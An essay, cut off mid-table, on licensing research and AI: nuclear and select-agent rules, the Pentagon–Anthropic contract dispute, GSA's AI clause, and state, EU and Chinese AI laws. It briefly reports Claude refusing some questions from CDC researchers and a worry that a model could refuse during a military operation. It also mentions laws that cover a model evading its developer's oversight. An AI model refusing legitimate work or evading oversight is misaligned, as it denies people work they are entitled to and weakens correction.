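The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the material needed for reactors and bombs. Congress replaced it in 1954 with an act that allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a licence. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued the licences. It can refuse an application, attach conditions and order a reactor to shut down. Universities need a licence just as power companies do, regardless of who pays for the reactor.

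Congress wanted research to continue, so the 1954 act directs the regulator to regulate research reactors only as much as safety and security require. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* counted 31 in operation in November 2024, mostly at universities. The largest produced 20 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a typical power reactor. The agency inspects research reactors of at least two megawatts every year and smaller ones every two years.

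Operators need licences as well. Each must pass a written exam and a practical test on a particular reactor, and the licence covers only that reactor. Dow Chemical, the only company on the agency's list, has had a 300-kilowatt reactor in Midland, Michigan, since 1967. The NRC's authority over Dow does not depend on the company receiving a research grant.

The licence also covers the fuel, which makes private work much easier to detect. Few plants can enrich uranium, and a supplier may ship it only after checking that the buyer is licensed to have it. Both parties report the transfer to a national database. A company that wanted to run a secret reactor would have to either find a supplier willing to break the law or enrich the uranium itself, which takes a large and conspicuous plant.

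Select agents are much harder to track. Officials must approve transfers between laboratories, and approved 231 in 2024, but microbes also occur in nature and can multiply from a tiny sample. That year, clinical and other laboratories sent the program 1,484 reports of listed agents identified in samples, and many of these laboratories were not registered. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a CDC notice, counts at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. Scientists can also build some viruses from synthetic DNA. Because pathogens are not scarce in the way uranium is, a licence requirement for them relies more on people coming forward and on the threat of prison.

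### The Department of Energy exception

Some of the country's most powerful research reactors don't need an NRC licence, because the Atomic Energy Act exempts most facilities that contractors run for the Department of Energy (DOE). One is the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. At 85 megawatts, it is more than four times as powerful as the largest research reactor under an NRC licence.

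The US Department of Energy (DOE) writes its safety requirements into the contracts of the companies and universities that run its sites. It can reduce a contractor's fee for poor performance or give the work to someone else, but it has little leverage over a contractor that would be hard to replace. DOE also covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, which removes one of their financial reasons to be careful.

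In 1988 Congress added civil penalties for violating DOE's nuclear safety rules, originally up to $100,000 a day for each violation. It exempted several non-profit contractors by name, including the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos and Livermore. A 2005 law ended that exemption for new contracts, but non-profit contractors still can't owe more in penalties in a year than DOE pays them in fees. The rules therefore rest partly on contract and partly on statute, and DOE remains both the contractors' customer and their regulator.

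Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to review safety at the weapons sites. The board can publish recommendations but can't order DOE to follow them. An advisory committee recommended in 1995 that outside regulators oversee nearly all of DOE's nuclear facilities, but DOE kept most of its authority.

President Trump has used the exception to help private companies. In May 2025 he ordered DOE to approve test reactors outside the national laboratories, and that August the department chose 11 projects. The companies pay for the reactors themselves. They need DOE's authorisation, but they need an NRC licence only if they go on to operate commercially. Here an agreement with the government exempts privately funded work from NRC licensing, whereas the funding and procurement terms in the earlier cases add duties.

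### Delay, capture and expertise

A licensing system can hold up useful research. Of the 15 applications that the Federal Select Agent Program considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years. Two dated from 2019, of which officials approved one and the other was withdrawn by the applicant. The program did not give reasons for the time taken, though some of it may have been spent building laboratories or correcting faults. The number of registered entities has mostly fallen since 2015, which might mean that the rules have deterred people, but the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

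One reply is that officials can concentrate on the most dangerous work. In 2010 President Obama acknowledged that the rules could discourage legitimate research, and ordered officials to create a top tier of agents with stricter security and to consider shortening the list. A revision in January 2025 removed the three *Brucella* bacteria, which CDC-supervised laboratories had registered more often than any other agents. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, taking 19 business days on average and meeting its 30-day target 88% of the time. These figures are reassuring for laboratories already in the system but do not measure how long a new applicant waits.

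Review through funding can be just as slow, as NIH's long pause on some grantees' projects shows. A statute can set a deadline and specify what happens if officials miss it, though automatic approval would be dangerous for work with Ebola virus.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC and promotion to the agency that later became DOE. This separation does not guarantee the NRC's independence, because the NRC still depends on the industry for much of its technical information and recovers most of its budget from fees.

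The Federal Select Agent Program has a similar conflict of interest, since the CDC and USDA run both the program and some of the laboratories it regulates. Under an agreement between the two agencies, USDA leads inspections of HHS laboratories and the CDC leads inspections of USDA laboratories, but GAO still concluded in 2017 that the program was not structurally independent. Funding agencies have a conflict too. NIH chose which projects it wanted to fund and then decided which of them to send for P3CO review. The danger of capture is a good reason to separate the regulator from the promoter, but a weak reason to prefer funding conditions.

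Expertise is harder to provide. Many of the people who could judge an unusual experiment already work in the laboratories that would need the licence, and they may not want to work for a government salary. A regulator can borrow outside scientists, as NIH does when it judges grant applications, but some of them will be the applicant's friends or rivals. It can also require the applicant to prove that the work is safe, so that officials only have to check the evidence. The regulator needs fewer experts if the rule covers only the most dangerous work. The select agent rules cover a few hundred sites, and the British embryo authority oversees a couple of dozen projects. Licensing all microbiology research would require far more reviewers and would probably lead to worse decisions.

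### How much power Congress can give an agency

Licensing statutes often leave important choices to officials. In the select agent law, Congress set some criteria for listing a pathogen but also let HHS use any others it thought appropriate. Adding a pathogen to the list can make an unregistered owner a criminal, and critics argue that elected legislators should make decisions of that kind.

The Constitution only loosely limits how far Congress can delegate its power. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, even though selling them then became a crime. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to reject a challenge to the fees that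 fund telephone and internet subsidies. The select agent law would probably survive a similar challenge because it has a clear aim and lists factors the agency must consider.

An agency is more likely to lose for stretching an old statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means and need not accept the agency's reading. If HHS used its list to require licences for whole fields of biology, a court could reject its reading of the statute or rule against it under the major questions doctrine.

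Congress can answer much of this objection by writing the trigger, the grounds for refusal and the right of appeal into the statute. But it has to leave some room for change to avoid the problem Britain has with its 14-day limit on embryo research.

### Licensing publication

The select agent rules require permission to possess a pathogen, but not to write about one. Scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and anyone may read it. A laboratory needs a certificate only if it rebuilds the virus. The rules regulate conduct, and courts generally allow such rules even if they make it harder for scientists to learn something they would like to publish.

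Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) was a rare case in which the government won a court order blocking publication. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, and allows the government to ask a court to stop its release. A federal judge in Wisconsin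 blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared that November, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

Scientific work can also consist of computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated strong encryption as a security risk, and its export rules required a licence to post the source code online, where foreigners could read it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials too much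 discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The decision lost its force as precedent when the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before they could decide.

Other courts have agreed that code can be speech, but have given the government more room to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. A law that requires permission to run an experiment is therefore much easier to defend in court than one that requires permission to describe it, and rules on code fall somewhere in between.

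The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 mostly avoids this problem by leaving publication to scientists and journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potential DGOF but need not. A funded project's safety plan can include telling a journal's publisher about the risks before submitting a paper. This is a condition on the grantee, not a licensing requirement for the journal.

An AI developer could make similar arguments against a licensing law. Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so a rule about training looks like a rule about conduct. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. But people can't read weights the way they read source code, so a court might protect weights less.

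## Review terms in government contracts with AI companies

An AI company might go to court to challenge a duty imposed by a licensing law, but it would have much weaker grounds to object if it had accepted the same duty in a contract to sell to the government. A federal agency could, for example, refuse to buy a chatbot unless outside experts tested it for dangerous abilities.

As a customer, though, the agency usually has a say only over the product and its delivery. A company can also turn down a sale more easily than a university can turn down its federal grants, since losing one customer may barely affect the company, while losing the grants may force the university to close laboratories.

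Some contracts, like grants, pay a company to do research, so a review term can cover that research directly. But the leading AI companies mostly sell the government access to models that investors and other customers have already paid to develop.

### Ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which has standard clauses on payment, inspection, changes and disputes. It gives the government powers that other customers rarely have. An agency can end a contract for its own convenience even if the company has done nothing wrong, and it then generally owes the company for the work done but not for lost profits. If the company breaks the contract, the agency can reject the work, terminate for cause and charge the company the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can also record a poor performance rating, which makes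 future contracts harder to win.

The company has weaker remedies. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains that a contractor in a dispute must typically keep working and file a claim afterwards, usually for money.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress lets the Pentagon and some other agencies use them, partly to attract companies that want to avoid the ordinary rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them either, so each side has only the rights it negotiated. A developer could negotiate the right to suspend its service, and an agency the right to inspect how a model was trained.

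Suppose a developer promises to let government experts test each new model, then releases one without the tests. Under a FAR contract, the agency could terminate for cause, and it might have a claim under the False Claims Act if the company had said the tests took place. Under an other transaction agreement, the agency's remedies would depend mostly on what the parties wrote. In both cases the agency could stop buying, but it normally couldn't stop the company from training or selling the model.

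Often the developer has no direct contract with the government for a particular use. For example, the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks through Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir. The terms for that use may be in a private agreement between Palantir and Anthropic, which gives the government and the developer even less control over each other.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

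In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four AI companies received agreements of up to that amount. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies could receive much less.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem, and had given the company a top-secret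 facility clearance while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to include "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

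On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The Act lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders, but it is unclear whether it could force a company to change the terms on which it sells a product. The threat shows that a company's freedom to decline a sale can depend on the government not using a statute against it.

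Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which applies only to the Pentagon, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies in general exclude a risky supplier from their contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

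Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the Pentagon-only statute in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its policies and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated business. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

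The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of FASCSA. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

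The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority did not dispute that the Pentagon-only statute requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, but it read FASCSA as requiring only a reasonable judgment that the supplier posed a risk. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required malice too. As evidence of risk, the majority pointed to Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms, and to the refusal of the commercial version of Claude to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had largely resolved the problem with refusals.

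The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, so this part of the reasoning could apply to any of them. An agency could perhaps use the same power against a developer that refused safety tests, but it could also use it against one whose safety measures it disliked. Seventeen former national security officials raised this concern in October, telling the court that companies could not keep their promises to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

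On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

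### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon, negotiated in a few days. Chief executive Sam Altman later admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI did not say whether the deal was a FAR contract, an other transaction agreement or something else, so outsiders can't tell what remedies OpenAI has.

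The terms OpenAI disclosed let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons refer to laws and Pentagon policies "as they exist today". Altman announced amendments on 2 March, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic and some users had begun a boycott. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the models.

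Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the surveillance clause. The government would decide first what the cited laws allow, and the word "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that a system collects incidentally. She thinks OpenAI's technical controls may protect people better than the contract's wording. OpenAI says it runs the models only in the cloud, monitors them with its own software and can check whether anyone has crossed its limits. These controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a lawsuit could not. But it is unclear whether the software or the contract would prevail if the software blocked a use that the contract allowed.

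Other companies have been willing to take Anthropic's place. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

### Tillipman's argument and the government's case

Tillipman argues that the United States is drifting toward "regulation by contract", in which private bargains settle questions that Congress should decide. A contract binds only its parties. The public may never see the full text, and the parties can change it without a vote, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did over a weekend. If the government breaks a term, the company's remedy usually comes months or years later. Ending the contract withdraws the technology but does not undo what has already happened, and in wartime even withdrawal may be impossible. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration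 would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

The government mainly argues that elected officials and military commanders, not vendors, should decide how to fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never have a veto over the Pentagon. The appeals court found it reasonable to worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government also says the disputed restrictions are unnecessary. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department does not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

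Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a more commercial reason in November. He complained, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what defence contractors do. He described broader restrictions than the California court did, which found it undisputed that Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions on the military.

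The government has a good argument about operations already under way, since a commander can't negotiate with a software company in the middle of a battle. But that argument doesn't address Tillipman's point that someone other than the Pentagon should set the rules in advance. Tillipman accepts that the Constitution and the surveillance laws bind the government whatever the contract says. She is concerned that those laws don't clearly settle what AI may do, and that the Pentagon gets to interpret them first.

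The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model. Neither side's demands would have required anyone to review a model before it was trained. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Given those priorities, the Pentagon is unlikely to ask for more safety review.

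### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has tried to write standard terms for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. Contractors would have given the government a licence to use their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused requests because of the vendor's own policies. The draft stated that this did not require a vendor to retrain its model. A vendor would probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked certain questions, but its obligations are less clear for refusals that came from training.

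After industry objected, GSA pulled back from the broad licence in a revised draft in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The agency adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations for a whole group of contracts, and has promised a formal rulemaking later. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts.

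The final clause is narrower than the drafts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the clause applies only when a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot only in its own back office is generally exempt.

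Several terms resemble parts of a safety review. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may stop using the model at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must give agencies commercially reasonable means of overseeing and interrupting the model. Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it.

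GSA's AI contract clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The main contractor must pass parts of the clause on to subcontractors that design or develop the model and handle government data. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a company reselling someone else's model may be responsible for duties that only the developer can carry out. Under the final clause, a contractor's liability for the cost of replacing its system after a termination for cause can't exceed 25% of the order.

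### Writing a term that covers training

A term about use normally matters only once the government receives the model. By then the developer has finished training it and has probably been using it internally for weeks or months. Before any customer has access, a new model might help the company's staff write software, or even attack other systems during a test. GSA's right to test a model covers none of this, because the government is testing a product it has already bought.

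The final GSA clause requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" its model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. This shows that an agency can set terms for how a company makes a model, not only what the model does. But the duty concerns accuracy, not dangerous abilities, and a developer that sells the same model to everyone would probably want it to be accurate anyway.

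An agency could go further by buying only models that had passed a specified review. The developer would have to show that independent experts had examined the training plan, tested the model before staff used it widely, and confirmed that the developer had fixed any serious problems. A false statement could expose the developer to liability under the False Claims Act. The requirement would cover the training of every model the government bought, but a company could still develop a more dangerous model and never offer it to an agency.

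To close that gap, an agency would have to make the term apply to the whole company. For example, the contract could require government tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, before anyone in the company used it. That would work like a funding condition that applies to an entire university.

| Term | Which models it covers | Does it cover training or internal use? |
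| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on what the customer may do, such as Anthropic's two restrictions | The model supplied | No |
| Government's right to test the model (GSA clause) | The model supplied | No, because the tests come after purchase |
| Duty to train for accuracy (GSA clause) | The model supplied | Training only, and only for accuracy |
| Proof of review before purchase | Each model the government buys | Yes |
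| Review of all large models | Every large model the company trains | Yes, but it may need authority from Congress |

### Limits on procurement power

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to include a clause in federal contracts that in effect required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The requirement covered people working on the contract and others who shared a workplace with them. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, so the requirement reached far beyond the goods and services the government was buying.

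Biden relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. It lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, which is meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit had let President Carter use it to hold contractors to wage and price limits, because the limits would probably reduce the government's costs. Biden's lawyers similarly argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish projects on time.

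Three federal appeals courts disagreed. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that the Act allows requirements related to particular projects, not a general public health rule for everyone who does business with the government. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit accepted the government's argument in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the court later withdrew its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

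A requirement to test the chatbot an agency is buying would almost certainly be lawful under these cases, because it specifies the product. A company-wide duty to review every large model is much closer to the vaccine mandate. The government could reply that the connection to procurement is stronger here, because today's internal model is often next year's product, and a company that loses control of one model may not be able to protect the others. A court might accept this for models the government is likely to buy, but the requirement would be harder to defend for a model the company used only for its own research. Congress could remove the doubt by authorising the requirement, but it could just as easily regulate the companies directly.

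Purchasing decisions are also subject to the First Amendment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a trash hauler's contract just because he had criticised its commissioners. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rests partly on the same protection. An agency can require a safety review, but it may lose in court if the evidence shows that it did so to punish a company for its opinions.

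### How much AI companies depend on federal sales

A procurement term works only if the company wants the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. That would have been about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion. An agreement of the same size would be about 0.03% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

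Cloud computing contracts are larger. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion until 2028. If Microsoft won every order, it would receive about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.6% of its revenue in fiscal year 2025. It also sells a lot of other software to federal agencies, so its total dependence is higher, but most of its customers are elsewhere. Palantir got about 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024 and would find it much harder to refuse a new term, but it mostly builds systems around other companies' models and does not train frontier models.

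Until the end of October, civilian agencies could buy Claude for $1 through GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates prices for the whole government. GSA has since replaced that offer with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase, and OpenAI has a 27-month deal with a 50% discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Companies that charge so little probably want new users and a good reputation more than revenue. GSA expanded its deal with Anthropic while the Pentagon was still excluding the company, so the government does not always coordinate how it uses its purchasing power.

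The government has more leverage through its contractors. Adevărul reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the $200 million ceiling. No court has confirmed the figure. A company that uses Claude to build something for the Pentagon may have to remove it, and might find it simpler to use one model for all its work. This is why Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic was so threatening, and why Judge Lin's ruling against it matters. The remaining designation covers the Pentagon's own supply chain.

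Anthropic could absorb the loss. It raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, about 400 times the agreement's ceiling. A smaller developer with fewer private customers might have given in. But training frontier models takes far more money than the Pentagon has offered any frontier developer for AI, so the developers whose models most need review are also the ones most able to turn down a contract.

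### Export controls

The government can also restrict a company's sales to other customers. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's Claude models, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Export controls are authorized by statute and apply even to companies that sell nothing to the government. Officials could in principle require safety tests before allowing a model to be exported, and a developer with many foreign customers would have a strong reason to agree.

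Such a condition would cover the transfer of a model to foreigners but not its development, so a company could train a model and use it domestically without export approval. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights could also argue that the government was requiring a licence for speech, as Daniel Bernstein did about his encryption program.

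## Statutes that bind AI developers whoever pays

Funding conditions, contracts and export controls do not cover a company that takes no grants, sells nothing to the government and uses its model only in its own country. The European Union, China and three American states have adopted rules that can apply to such a company, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. These rules do not depend on who paid for the model, so something else must determine when they apply.

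### What triggers the duties

Most AI laws use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as their first test of whether they apply. A developer can estimate this number in advance from how many chips it will use and for how long. California's law and the leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both apply above 10^26 operations. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25, a tenth as much.

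Counting operations leaves less room for argument than deciding whether a virus has become more harmful. Under both California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the count includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model even though neither stage alone crosses the threshold.

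The number of training operations is only a rough guide to danger, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a small model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful for making a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If dangerous models could be trained with fewer operations than the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

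Legislators often add a revenue test to spare small companies. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. But such a test also exempts a company that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. The commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* calls the same gap in an earlier federal draft the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions before it had a product. Congress could close the gap by counting a developer's spending on AI, whether or not it has sales.

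Laws also differ in when the duties begin. In the EU, most begin when a company places a model on the market. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

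The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

Under California's SB 53, the company does the review, and the state cannot reject the result. Before the law, a developer that ignored its published safety policy usually faced only embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does so. The developer can still weaken its safety framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

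New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition, brought the text close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

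Illinois went further than either with SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations. An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to falsely claim that it followed its procedures, but a compliance audit does not assess whether the procedures were good enough.

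### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models began in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

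The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore train a model far above the threshold, and test it in-house, largely outside the Act.

The law is less clear about a company's use of its own unreleased model. According to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but is not binding, the duties should not apply if the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. The exemption would probably not apply if the company's support staff relied on the model to answer customers. If engineers used it to write code for the company's next chatbot, lawyers could argue either way about whether that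 use was essential.

The Commission has tried to cover earlier stages through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess systemic risks during development as well as at release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, so the promise has some legal value, but the exemptions remain.

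### China

Of the rules now in force, China's come closest to requiring review based on the kind of research. Ten government bodies issued the *Measures for Ethics Review of Science and Technology (Trial)* in 2023, effective that December. The rules cover research on people and animals, and other work that could pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. They apply to companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals, regardless of who funds the work.

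An organisation whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee of at least seven people. The committee must approve a project before it starts, and should normally decide within 30 days. For projects on a national list, government departments also arrange a second review by outside experts. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. Draft measures on AI ethics published by the industry ministry in August 2025 also explicitly covered companies.

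The rules bind privately funded AI companies, but a company's own committee is usually the only reviewer. The company also has some influence over whether a committee sees a project, because someone must first judge whether the work is sensitive. Enforcement also depends partly on public funding. Under China's science and technology law, officials can recover government funding from violators and bar them from publicly funded projects.

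China has separate rules for generative AI, such as chatbots, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. They therefore do not cover a model used only within a company, and the EU's rules usually do not either.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Each of the bill's tiers adds duties to those of the tier below it.

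| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
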